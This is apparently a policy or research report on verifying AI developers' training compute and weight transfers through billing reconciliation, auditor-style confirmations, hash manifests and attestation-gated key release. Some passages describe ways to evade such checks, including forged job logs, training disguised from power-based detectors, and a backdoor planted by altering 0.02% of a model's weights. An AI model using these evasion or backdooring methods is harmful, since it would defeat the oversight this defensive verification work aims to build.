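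The design makes sense for a cap on sales, where the rule concerns what the provider supplied. It only partly tests a developer's claim, because the audit doesn't use the developer's records. The cross-check in the third step compares the provider's job records with its own bills, so it can reveal a missing job or an arithmetic mistake but not a false declaration. In the example, a provider that assumed 40% utilisation would report 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and BIS would not know whether that was one training run or thirty. If the provider also reported the hours used to calculate that figure, someone could later compare them with the developer's log.

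In a study for the Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's view, Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator check the training compute a developer reports against information from cloud providers. The providers would tell the regulator the type and size of the developer's workloads. To estimate the size, the regulator could use the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation, or records of activity such as the data traffic between chips. Erben and colleagues consider the activity records more precise, but say that either method gives only an upper bound on the size of a training run.

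If a developer's rental from a provider is below the threshold, the regulator can clear the developer, at least for that provider. If the rental is larger, the regulator still has to match individual jobs.

Erben and colleagues think this matching is technically feasible but expect the legal side to be harder. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. They suggest considering a voluntary version, in which regulators encourage developers to request their providers' data as proof of compliance, but no law requires the providers to supply it. This version might appeal only to honest developers, since one with something to hide would have no reason to request the data.

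They also suggest inferring the hours of hardware use from the energy consumed in training, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. This would help catch careless reporting, but it is a weaker test of deliberate fraud because the energy figure may come from the same developer.

### The Two-Ledger Model

The most fully worked-out test of such a reconciliation concerns companies that buy AI services, not developers that train models. Acharya (2026), in *The Two-Ledger Model*, starts from a business whose software calls AI models from several vendors. The vendors' bills don't show what each customer order or insurance claim cost. Acharya's solution is to keep a settlement ledger of the bills and an attribution ledger, in which the business records and prices every model call as it happens. At the end of each period, the business calculates for each vendor and product:

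Δ = amount billed − total cost of recorded calls

It then divides Δ into differences in rates, usage near the period's boundary, reserved but idle capacity, and unrecorded usage. In one hypothetical month, Δ is 7.4% of a vendor's bill. Rates account for 1.1 percentage points, timing for 0.8 and idle capacity for 1.5. The remaining 4.0 come from a team that was paying for a model with a corporate card. The business can also run the comparison in the other direction to list charges at the wrong price and recorded calls that the vendor never billed.

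Most of these categories appear in the 12.0 million-hour example, as billing dates, idle nodes and the residual. Differences in rates do not affect that example because the verifier compares hours instead of money.

Acharya tested the method in a simulation of 20,000 business transactions, which generated 109,792 model calls. The simulated bills included unrecorded usage equal to 0–8% of recorded usage. They also included shifted billing dates, rounded quantities, a reserved pool that was 15% idle, a 3% overcharge on one product and a 2% omission on another. Acharya gave the reconciliation program only the data a real finance team would have. At every level of unrecorded usage, the program estimated the unrecorded share of the bill to within 0.24 percentage points. When the true share was 6.56%, for example, it estimated 6.33%. It also identified the exact overcharge and raised no false alarms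 about other products.

Part of the small shortfall came from unrecorded usage near the period's boundary, where an innocent explanation can hide some of what the program is looking for. A compute verifier faces the same risk, so it has good reason to require that late billing appear in the previous quarter's records.

The simulation suggests that the arithmetic works but provides little evidence about whether the method would detect fraud. All the data were synthetic, Acharya chose the error rates, and the method has yet to be tried in a real company. The test did not include training runs. More importantly, it did not include forged records. The unrecorded calls were missing from the records, and the program took the amount of idle capacity from the contract. A developer that wanted to hide a run could invent job entries to fill the gap or claim that busy chips had been idle. A verifier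 would learn much more from a test with forged logs.

### What a bill reveals about the work

Billing data shows what a customer could have run. Erben and colleagues treat tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network, used for long enough, as evidence of a large training run. Renting 300 chips for a week provides far too little compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. But the invoice for a large cluster would be the same whether the customer used it to train one model, train forty smaller ones or answer users' questions.

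Bills for ready-made models are more specific. The four vendors that *Beyond Training* (2026) examines all bill by the number of tokens that the model read, produced and, where relevant, used for reasoning, and they return these counts for each request. If a developer bought synthetic data this way, a verifier could match the purchase request by request, although both parties' counts would come from the vendor. The bill would show that the developer had run an existing model, but not whether the developer later trained another model on the output.

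To distinguish training from other work on rented chips, the verifier needs readings from the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described this kind of classification as not yet systematically tested against customers who disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since begun to test this. It trains a classifier on more than 1,400 labelled records, covering over 100 hours of hardware readings, and considers operators who try to deceive the classifier.

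*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the electric current that a GPU drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. A detector that had learned only the patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good laboratory result, but if each of 5,400 chips had its own detector with the same error rate, the verifier would receive about 600 false alarms an hour. Also, if the operator secretly trains a model while the detector is learning what permitted work looks like, the detector can miss later training without showing any sign of a fault.

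A single meter for the whole facility would remove the need for a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on simulated power data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most successful disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

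If such detectors also work in real data centres, they would be most useful for the 1.5 million hours that only the developer's log describes. Besides recognising training, the verifier would need to know how many chips were training together and for how long, because many of the small experiments in that log are training too.

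## How accountants and auditors resolve unmatched obligations

An obligation is something one party to a deal owes the other. A developer owes its hosting provider payment, the provider owes the developer the chips the developer reserved, and a company that received a model's weights may owe their return or deletion. If only one party has recorded an obligation, or the two records differ, someone has to find out why. In the example of the 12.0 million-hour bill, the verifier could explain all but 0.6 million hours. The right response to those hours depends on the cause of the mismatch.

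### Causes of a mismatch

| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A developer buys prepaid credits in March and uses them in May | The provider's credit ledger, with dates of purchase and use |
| Error | A provider allocates 1,024 chips and bills for 1,042 | The allocation log and a corrected invoice |
| Dispute | A developer refuses to pay for two days when, it says, half the cluster was down | The provider's incident log, the contract's terms on outages, and a signed settlement |
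| Different valuation | The provider counts every reserved hour, and the developer counts only the hours when its jobs ran | The contract's definition of a billable hour, and the scheduler log |
| Omission | A developer leaves a subsidiary's rental out of its declaration | The provider's invoice to the subsidiary |
| Invention | A developer logs experiments that never happened, to cover a secret training run | The allocation log and hardware readings for the same machines |

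Prepaid credits can distort a compute total if one party counts them at the wrong time. The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, made a similar error with money for the security forces of partner countries. According to the inspector general's audit in the Department of War's *Financial Section* (2025), it recorded the money as spent when it moved it into a trust fund, before anyone had bought the goods, which led to a misstatement of $18.9 billion. If a developer bought credits in March for chips that became available in May, counting the credits on purchase would overstate its compute in March and understate it in May. The verifier should therefore count the hours when the chips were actually available to the developer.

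An error also differs from an estimate that turns out to be wrong. The U.S. Treasury's *Notes to the Financial Statements* (2026) define errors as mathematical mistakes, misapplied accounting rules, and the oversight or misuse of facts that existed when the accountants prepared the statements. By that definition, a developer that assumed 40% utilisation and later measured 45% has revised an estimate, but it made an error if it already had the measurement and ignored it.

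The cause isn't always obvious from the mismatch. Suppose a developer's records show that a hosting provider deleted its copy of the weights on 1 June, but the provider has no such entry. The provider may be waiting for its backups to expire, or may have deleted the weights without logging it. It may believe the contract lets it keep a copy, or the developer may never have asked it to delete the weights. To narrow down the cause, the verifier needs the deletion request with proof of delivery, the relevant clause of the contract, and a signed statement from the provider that gives the file's hash and everywhere it stored the file. The statement can't prove that no other copy survives.

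### Asking the other party

Auditors often investigate an open item by writing to the other party, a procedure called external confirmation. *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the rules for these confirmations in audits of US listed companies for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

A positive request calls for a reply in every case. The auditor can state a figure and ask whether the other party agrees, or leave a blank for the other party to fill in. The PCAOB notes that blank forms may produce more reliable evidence but fewer replies, because they take more work to complete.

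For compute, the blank form is better. An employee of the provider who sees "9.0 million accelerator-hours" on a form can agree without looking anything up, and a provider that wants to help its customer learns which number to give. The verifier should ask for every account that belongs to the listed companies, the chips allocated to each account with start and end times, the hours billed, and any free credits or side agreements. A developer probably has few enough providers that the verifier can follow up with any that don't reply.

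A negative request calls for a reply only if the other party disagrees, so silence may mean either that the figure is right or that nobody read the letter. Under the PCAOB's standard, negative requests are never sufficient on their own. The international standard, ISA 505, treats them as less persuasive but lets auditors rely on them as the only substantive test under certain conditions, according to *External confirmations in an ISA audit* by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. ICAEW gives the example of checking whether a bank has understated its retail customers' deposits.

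Negative requests make sense for savings accounts because savers have a reason to complain if their balance is too low. A hosting provider that has been paid has no similar reason to correct what a developer told a regulator. Negative requests would therefore be a poor way to look for under-reported compute.

The auditor must also control the correspondence. The PCAOB requires auditors to choose the items and to exchange requests and replies directly with the other party. If a reply goes to the audited company first, the auditor asks the sender to send it again, and an answer given only by telephone counts as no answer. An auditor may use an electronic service unless the audited company could override the controls that protect the messages. A compute verifier that followed these rules would refuse a usage report that the provider had sent through the developer. The rules make tampering harder,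 but they can't stop the two parties from agreeing on a false reply.

If the reply differs from the company's figure, auditors call the difference an exception. They must decide whether the exceptions, separately or together, indicate a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls, or both. In the earlier example, the provider billed 0.3 million hours late. This suggests that its billing system can miss hours, so the verifier should look for other missed hours, but it isn't evidence that the developer made a false claim.

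If nobody replies, the auditor follows up and then turns to other evidence. To check an unpaid customer bill, for example, the auditor can look for a later payment, shipping documents or a signed contract. A compute verifier could examine the developer's later payments to the provider and the contract between them. These records are weaker evidence than a reply, because the developer would supply most of them and could leave some out.

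For cash and customer debts, the PCAOB also lets auditors read the outside party's records directly, for instance by viewing a bank account on the bank's secure website. A provider could give a verifier read-only access to its allocation logs in the same way. This would avoid copying errors and selective replies, but the verifier would still depend on the provider to keep honest logs.

### Dates, old items and materiality

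Many mismatches arise around the end of a reporting period. In a cut-off test, an auditor checks that the company recorded the last deliveries before that date and the first ones after it in the right periods. For compute, the verifier would compare allocation logs with invoices for the days around the end of the quarter, and divide any job that ran past midnight on the last day between the two quarters.

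Accountants also list open items by age, because a timing difference should disappear without a correction. If a developer attributes a mismatch to a late invoice, the invoice should arrive within one or two billing cycles. If it hasn't arrived after 90 days, the verifier should stop treating the item as a timing difference and look for an omission or an invented entry. If a contract allows 30 days for deleting weights, an unconfirmed deletion becomes overdue on day 31.

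While investigating an unmatched item, an accountant may record it in a suspense account, which temporarily holds entries that nobody can yet classify. This is useful as long as someone clears the account. But its balance alone can hide problems, because an unexplained shortfall of 0.6 million hours on one cluster and a surplus of 0.6 million on another would add up to zero. A verifier should therefore list every item separately, with its date, a person responsible for it and a deadline.

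Some items are too small to pursue. Auditors call an error material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts, and they usually start by setting a monetary threshold. For compute, the legal threshold is a better starting point. The residual is material if it and the residuals from earlier quarters could together contain a run that the developer should have reported. By that test, the 0.6 million hours in the earlier example are not material on their own.

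A small entry that the developer invented deserves more attention than a larger timing difference, because it casts doubt on the rest of the log. No undeclared copy of the weights is safe to ignore, since one is enough to run the model.

### Starting from the provider's records

To find debts that a company has left out of its books, an auditor starts with suppliers' statements, records of goods received and payments made after the year ended, then traces each one to the books. An auditor checking that recorded assets exist can start with the books and look for each asset, but an omitted debt has no entry to follow up. According to the PCAOB, confirmation can also help establish whether the recorded debts and unpaid bills are complete.

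Under-reported compute is like an unrecorded debt. The verifier should start with the provider's allocation log and trace each block of machines to the developer's declaration. It should also write to providers with which the developer reports little or no business. Auditors checking for unrecorded debts often select suppliers with small or zero balances, because those balances could be leaving out large debts.

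A developer with a secret run has a reason to exaggerate its small experiments and idle time, because every hour it assigns to them reduces the residual. A complete reconciliation therefore has to run in both directions, and for these hours the verifier should start with the developer's entries and look for evidence that each one is true.

A large developer's log may contain too many jobs to check them all. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

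1 − (1 − p)^n

Each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a true entry, so the probability that all n are true is (1 − p)^n. If 2% of the entries are false, 150 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

The formula assumes that the log is much longer than the sample and that the verifier recognises every false entry it samples. If it recognises only half of them, p effectively falls to 1% and the chance of success to 78%. This is a risk with the developer's experiments, where a convincing job name may be hard to disprove.

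Sampling jobs also works badly if the developer has hidden everything in one large entry, because a sample of 150 from 10,000 entries would include it only 1.5% of the time. Auditors can avoid this by sampling units of money instead of invoices, which makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times more likely to be picked than a $1,000 one. A verifier could sample accelerator-hours from the provider's log in the same way.

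At the chips' 16-bit peak rate, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would take at least 2.8 million of the 12.0 million hours, or 23%. Twelve hours chosen at random would include at least one from the hidden run about 96% of the time. Splitting the run into a thousand false jobs wouldn't change these odds, because the run would still take the same number of hours. The verifier would still have to establish what the chips were doing in each selected hour, which is harder than selecting the hours.

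An auditor can find a job that the developer left out of its log by sampling the provider's entries, provided that the provider recorded the allocation. Sampling the developer's entries can't reveal the omission, however large the sample is. If both parties left the job out, the auditor can't find it from either log.

### Unmatched balances in the US government

The US government has years of experience with two-sided records that don't agree. Federal agencies buy from and sell to one another, so one agency's purchase should appear as a sale in another's books. When the Treasury combines the accounts of 167 federal entities, it subtracts these internal transactions. This works properly only if both agencies recorded the transaction in the same year and for the same amount.

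The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government's combined accounts for Congress, describes the process in its *Independent Auditor's Report* for the year that ended on 30 September 2025. The Treasury compares the totals that agencies report for their dealings with one another and sends the main agencies a scorecard of differences every quarter. In both 2024 and 2025, the Treasury worked with agencies to reduce the differences to amounts it judged immaterial. It then removed the remaining differences by adjusting the government's net cost.

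This is real progress, but it applies to summary totals. Several agencies still couldn't match all their individual transactions, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a total. GAO still treats the problem as a material weakness, meaning a failure of controls serious enough that a significant misstatement could go undetected. It is also one of three major obstacles to an audit opinion on the government's main financial statements. GAO has been unable to give that opinion for any year since 1997.

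A verifier of AI compute shouldn't copy the Treasury's final adjustment. Removing a small difference is a reasonable way to finish a set of national accounts, but it doesn't explain the difference. A verifier that removed unexplained differences would lose the information it needs to notice a pattern over several quarters.

The Defense Department is another of GAO's three obstacles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), auditors were unable to express an opinion in any of the department's eight audits, the latest of which was for 2025. The department's inspector general found that it had not recorded all the necessary information about the other party to each transaction. Without that information, it couldn't reliably match a buyer's entry with a seller's.

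In the last two quarters of the year, parts of the department made more than 5,665 accounting adjustments without supporting documents, totaling over $859 billion. Their reasons for making adjustments include bringing detailed records into line with the main ledger and making transactions between agencies agree. For comparison, the department's gross costs for the whole year were $1.5 trillion. The $859 billion is a sum of bookkeeping entries, not of missing money, but auditors lacked the documents to tell whether those entries were right.

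Payments can also go unmatched. In federal accounting, "obligation" has a narrower meaning than it does in this report. The Department of Defense defines it as the amount of orders, contracts, services received and similar transactions that will require payment. Each payment should correspond to an obligation. A payment without one is an unmatched disbursement, and it becomes "overaged" if nobody finds the match within a set time. The department's *Unmatched Disbursements, Negative Unliquidated Obligations, and In-Transit Disbursements* (2010) has sections on which payments to investigate first, how much research each old item requires, and how to request permission to stop researching.

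Although the department has long had written procedures for investigating mismatches, GAO reports that auditors continue to find deficiencies in how it reconciles its payments with the Treasury's records. The Department of War's auditors also found too little documentation to support its $49.8 billion in unpaid bills. Such procedures are of limited use if the people who recorded the transactions didn't keep the details.

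Fixing a mismatch can weaken the evidence. Under an older rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* (2000), an accounting office that found no obligation before making a payment could record one itself if the case met specific criteria. That may be a sensible way to pay a genuine bill, but the new obligation isn't independent evidence that someone had placed the order. The same is true of a contract that a developer and a provider sign after a verifier asks about unexplained hours. The verifier should check when each document was created and treat later ones as explanations.

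The department's trouble with property held by contractors is closer to the problem of tracking weights. It relied on contractors to account for government property without overseeing them effectively. For the F-35 fighter, it left a worldwide pool of spare parts out of its accounts. Officials had not used their contracts to request the financial data they needed to value the parts, and the inspector general couldn't say how large the omission was. A developer that relies on its hosting providers to track copies of its weights could also end up with records that omit some copies, without knowing how many.

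Errors can also surface long after an auditor has closed the books. In its 2025 accounts, the U.S. Treasury adjusted an opening balance by $194.7 billion to correct errors from before the 2024 financial year, at the Defense Department and in the accounts for foreign military sales. A compute verifier should therefore keep old records and be willing to reopen a closed quarter.

An AI verifier would have some advantages over the Treasury. A developer may rent from only a few providers, and each provider's metering already counts hours consistently. But a developer near a legal threshold might have a lot to gain from hiding a purchase, while most federal agencies have little to gain from hiding one from each other. The government's experience mainly shows how difficult matching can be even among organisations that are supposed to cooperate.

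### One contract in two sets of accounts

Publicly traded companies disclose some of their future obligations, so it might be possible to check a large compute deal using published accounts alone. In the United States, the supplier reports "remaining performance obligations", the value of services that customers have firmly ordered but not yet received. The buyer reports purchase commitments, which are binding promises to pay for things it hasn't yet received. One might expect the two figures for the same contract to agree.

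The two companies' figures for the same contract can differ widely even if both follow the rules. The example below uses invented figures for a contract that the companies announce as worth $12 billion, between a supplier whose financial year ends on 30 September and a buyer whose year ends on 31 December.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Announced value | 12.0 |
| Extra capacity that the buyer may order but doesn't have to | −2.0 |
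| Compute delivered by 30 September | −0.6 |
| **Supplier's remaining performance obligation** | **9.4** |
| Compute delivered from October to December | −0.4 |
| Payment in advance for later compute | −0.5 |
| Part that the buyer reports as a lease | −3.0 |
| **Buyer's purchase commitment** | **5.5** |

The supplier's figure is $3.9 billion higher than the buyer's. Of that, $0.4 billion is a timing difference, because the two companies closed their books three months apart. The other $3.5 billion arises because the two figures measure different things. An advance payment reduces the money the buyer owes without reducing the compute the supplier still has to deliver. If the contract gives the buyer control of particular machines or buildings, the buyer may have to report part of its commitment as a lease, in a different note to its accounts. US rules sometimes let the supplier treat a combined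 lease and service as a service alone, so the supplier can report the whole amount in one figure.

An outsider usually couldn't complete this table. The supplier's published total covers many customers and the buyer's covers many suppliers, often with no breakdown by contract. A US company must disclose when a single customer accounts for at least 10% of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer. A privately held developer may publish no accounts. To separate the figures, a verifier would need the contract, the delivery schedule and the payment records.

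A perfect match also wouldn't show how much compute the developer had used. A commitment covers future deliveries, and its dollar value doesn't give the number of hours. For example, $5.5 billion would buy 2.75 billion accelerator-hours at $2 per hour, but only 1.83 billion at $3.

Published accounts are more useful for finding out whom to ask. If a supplier announces a large contract with a developer whose declaration doesn't list that supplier, the declaration may be incomplete, and the verifier can send the supplier a blank confirmation request.

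## Matching the sending and receiving records of a weight transfer

Published accounts can show that a developer and a hosting provider do business, but not which files one sent to the other. The verifier needs each party's own record of the transfer to identify those files.

Suppose a developer sends a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, to a provider that will sell access to it. At two bytes per weight, the files take up 810 gigabytes (GB):

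405 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 810 × 10^9 bytes

The transfer takes about 65 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits (12.5 GB) a second, and less than two hours at 1 gigabit a second. A training run, by contrast, occupies thousands of chips for months and leaves traces in power bills and invoices.

### What each party should record

| Field | Developer's entry | Hosting provider's entry | What the comparison tests |
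|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name and release number | Name under which it serves the model | Whether both mean the same release |
| Files | Sizes and hashes, computed before sending | Sizes and hashes, computed after arrival | Whether the files arrived intact |
| Parties | Legal entity and account that sent the files | Legal entity, account and storage location that received them | Whether the files went where the developer claims |
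| Time | Start and end of the upload | Start and end of the download | Whether both entries describe the same transfer |
| Permitted uses | Contract clause, for example "serve customers, no fine-tuning" | The same clause | Whether the contract allows what the provider later did |
| Later copies | Copies the developer authorised | Every copy made, with its location | Whether the provider made copies without permission |
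| Deletion | Date of the request and deadline | Time, place and method for each copy | Whether any declared copy is still outstanding |

The provider has to compute its hashes from the files on its own disks. If it copies the hashes from the developer's list, the two records will match even when the files are damaged or missing.

Nuclear accountants keep a sender's figure separate from a receiver's for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) sets out the procedure for states that report to it. The receiving facility first records a delivery at the shipper's stated weight. If its own measurement differs, it reports the difference in a separate entry, dated to when it found the discrepancy. The original figure stays visible, so an inspector can see what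 each party measured.

### From signed manifest to deployment

In the example, the developer divides the model into 162 files of 5 GB each. It computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest cryptographically.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains why the older ways of signing software, either as one large package or file by file, suit models poorly. For example, if the developer signs each file separately, somebody could replace one of the 162 files with its version from an earlier release, and every signature would still be valid. A single signature on the manifest covers the whole set.

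The provider downloads the files, computes their hashes and compares them with the manifest. It also checks that the developer signed this manifest. If one processor core can hash 2 GB a second, it needs almost seven minutes for the whole model, but several cores can hash different files at once. The provider then signs a receipt that lists the hashes it computed. If it copies the model to data centres in three regions, it repeats the check in each one and adds three entries to its list of copies.

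Software for the developer's half of this already exists. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer have released version 1.0 of a library that signs and verifies whole directories of model files. By default it uses Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity such as a work account, so the developer doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore also records each signature in a transparency log, a list that anyone can audit. If a developer signed two different models under one name and sent them to different customers, the log would contain both signatures.

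Google recommends checking the signature whenever somebody uploads a model to a public repository, selects it for deployment or trains it further. It adds that the method protects users only if nobody has compromised the developer's training systems. Like the signed training records described earlier, a model's signature shows who vouched for the files but doesn't show whether that developer told the truth about the training.

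The log is also incomplete for this purpose, because it records that somebody signed a model but not that anyone sent it. A provider could partly fix this by also logging its signed receipt, which would make it hard for either party to backdate the transfer later. For a confidential model, the parties might prefer a log that only the verifier can read, since the timing of public entries could reveal a developer's release plans.

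Signing tools are mature enough to use now, but many people who handle models don't use them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write that developers' claims about training and release are rarely bound cryptographically to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks the evidence before a company admits a model to its trusted systems. In a paper described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly advise companies to verify a model's signature before testing its behaviour, and to list any unsigned model as an open risk.

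### Why honest transfers fail to match

Even a small change to a file changes its hash, so the verifier can't tell from a mismatch whether the provider changed the format or received a different model. Hosting providers have good reason to change the format, because the one a developer ships is often not the cheapest to run.

| Change | New size | Why the hashes differ | What the verifier needs |
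|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the files differently | 810 GB | Each file begins and ends in a new place | The packing method |
| Encrypting the files again | About 810 GB | A new key or random starting value produces different bytes | Hashes from before encryption and after decryption |
| Converting to 8-bit numbers | About 405 GB | Each weight is stored in a different form | The conversion program, its version and its settings |
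| Fine-tuning | 810 GB | Training changes the weights | The original's hash and a signed record of the training |

A record of derived files resolves most of these mismatches. Each time the provider makes a new version, it logs the hashes of the source files, what it did to them, the program and settings it used, and the hashes of the resulting files. The verifier can then use these entries to trace the 8-bit files on the provider's machines back to the developer's signed manifest.

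Tinfoil, a company that hosts models inside isolated hardware, does something like this for repackaged files. Its configuration file lists each model's public repository, the exact version, a hash of the package Tinfoil built from that version, and the packing scheme. Since the packing tool is public, anyone with the original files should be able to repeat the packing and get the same hash.

The verifier can check an 8-bit conversion the same way, as long as the program always gives the same output for the same input. The verifier also needs access to the weights, which the developer may refuse. The provider could instead run the conversion on hardware that signs a statement of which files went in and which came out.

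Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat exactly. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order on a second run, which changes the rounding errors, so even an honest repetition can produce different files. The easiest solution is for the provider to save its changes in an adapter, a small separate file that the software combines with the original weights when it runs the model. The original files are then unchanged and keep their hashes.

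Without an adapter, a verifier that could read both models might measure how much their weights differ, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. A small difference would be decent evidence that one model came from the other, but it wouldn't show that the change was harmless. Help Net Security reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters, which would be about 81 million in a model with 405 billion.

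Work on a common format for these records is at an early stage. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed evidence from the training data to each of the model's outputs, including a check on quantization, the conversion of weights to lower-precision numbers. It is a single-author draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, and the version of 31 March 2026 was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

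When the arrangement ends, the deletion request should cover every file derived from the original weights as well as the weights themselves. A provider that deletes the original 810 GB but keeps the 8-bit version still has a working model.

### Why copies don't balance

Matching tests the transfers that somebody declared. To find undeclared ones, an inspector of nuclear material would draw up a balance:

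Material unaccounted for = opening stock + inputs − outputs − closing stock

If a store starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should contain 90 kg. If inspectors find only 88 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats this difference as an estimate of how much might have been available to divert. It doesn't regard it as proof of diversion, because measurements have errors. Where a facility handles countable items instead of loose material, the agency normally expects the difference to be zero.

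This method doesn't work for model weights, even though copies can be counted, because sending a file leaves the original in place. If a developer starts with one copy, receives none, sends one to a provider and still has one at the end, the balance is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, and every honest transfer would give the same meaningless result.

The developer can fix the arithmetic by counting the copy it made for the provider as an input. The table compares the corrected balance with the uranium store's when a thief has taken 2 kg of uranium and the developer has secretly made and sent one extra copy.

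| Entry | Uranium | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 kg | 1 copy |
| Declared inputs | +20 kg | +1 copy |
| Declared outputs | −30 kg | −1 copy |
| Closing stock found | −88 kg | −1 copy |
| **Unaccounted for** | **2 kg** | **0 copies** |

If a developer leaves both the creation and the departure of an extra copy of the weights out of its records, the balance is zero whether or not the leak happened, because the copy was never in the opening stock. Stolen uranium, by contrast, is missing from the store.

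A hidden copy does use storage, and chips when it runs, but the amounts are small compared with the totals a verifier could try to balance. In a data centre with 100 petabytes of disks, 810 GB is less than a thousandth of 1% of the storage. The weights fit on 11 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or on six after conversion to 8-bit, although a working service needs some extra memory. Eleven chips are 0.2% of the 5,400-chip cluster in the earlier example, where 5% of the bill was unexplained. Compute accounting that is good enough to rule out a large secret training run could therefore easily miss a small service running on stolen weights.

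### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

If nobody can count the copies, the developer can try to make stray ones useless by encrypting the weights before sending them and arranging for the key to reach only machines it has approved.

This depends on a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip or server whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such an environment can serve a model. The hardware computes hashes, called measurements, of the software it has loaded and signs them with a built-in key to produce an attestation. A key service compares the attestation with the list of approved software and, if they match, allows the weights to be decrypted inside the environment. The provider can then run the model without being able to read its weights.

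NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* already lists the parts companies need to run somebody else's confidential model on their own machines. These include an encrypted store for the model, a verifier that checks evidence from both the processor and the GPU, and a key service. The model's developer controls the software that runs inside the protected environment.

Releasing a key can leave its own record, which is useful for reconciliation. If the key service logs its releases, the verifier can compare that log with the provider's list of deployments. The counts won't match exactly, because a machine that restarts may need the key again, but a release to a machine missing from the provider's list would warrant an inquiry.

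Attestation shows that particular software started on genuine hardware, but not that the software is safe. A program that can export the weights will pass the check if the developer approved it by mistake. Like the weights, the key that decrypts them can be copied. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, and anyone who extracts it can decrypt every copy of the weights encrypted with it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers only the period when the model is answering requests, and they warn that insecure backups elsewhere could defeat it. It also leaves out the security of the connections between AI chips, which is a serious omission for a model that needs at least 11 chips. For models with dangerous capabilities, they suggest that a developer may want to keep the weights isolated from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't access them directly. There would then be no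 readable original to leak, but the design would have to cover training as well.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services with some of these protections, and NVIDIA's H100 supports them on the chip. Outsiders still have trouble confirming that a cloud company has prevented its own staff from gaining access. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Amazon commissioned or allowed a third party to examine its system to check this.

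### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in isolated hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification that combines a model's identity with the conditions for unlocking it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

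The manifest names the weights and lists the approved versions of the serving software and the hardware evidence required. Two parties sign it: the developer and a custodian, which operates the key service. A customer who wants to run the model then goes through these steps:

1. The customer's machine asks the key service for access and receives a random challenge that works only once.
2. The machine returns an attestation that includes the challenge, the measurement of its software and a temporary public key.
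3. The service checks the evidence against the manifest, and also checks that it is fresh and that nobody has revoked the approval.
4. If everything agrees, the service encrypts the model's key so that only the machine with the matching temporary key can open it.

The challenge prevents the customer from reusing an old attestation. The temporary key prevents one machine from using another's evidence to obtain the model's key. Once a machine has the model's key, it must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key from memory.

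A manifest with two signatures is close to the jointly witnessed entry that ordinary transfer records lack. The signatures show that the developer and the custodian agreed on the conditions, but they don't show that any machine met them. Evidence that a machine did would have to come from the key service's records, which are most useful if the custodian is independent of both the developer and the customer. WCM can also incorporate a signature from the model-signing library, which would link the unlocked weights to the developer's original files.

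The specification hasn't reached version 1.0. Siddique ran a public example in which the key service released a placeholder key to approved software and withheld the key when he changed the software's measurement. The example used made-up evidence and loaded no weights. OPAQUE's software also passed 91 tests of signatures, key release, continuing custody and the ancestry of derived models. These tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check on the GPU, and Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification.

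OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The article also notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from the hardware, and that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. WCM is a promising format whose decision rules work in software, but no one has yet shown that it protects a large model in commercial use.

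### Matching hashes between data centres

Another idea, so far only suggested informally, is for agreements between rival states to let a developer spread a training run over several data centres if inspectors monitor all of them and every hash of data leaving one site matches a hash of data arriving at another. Data that left one site without arriving at another would show up as an unmatched hash, and might have leaked.

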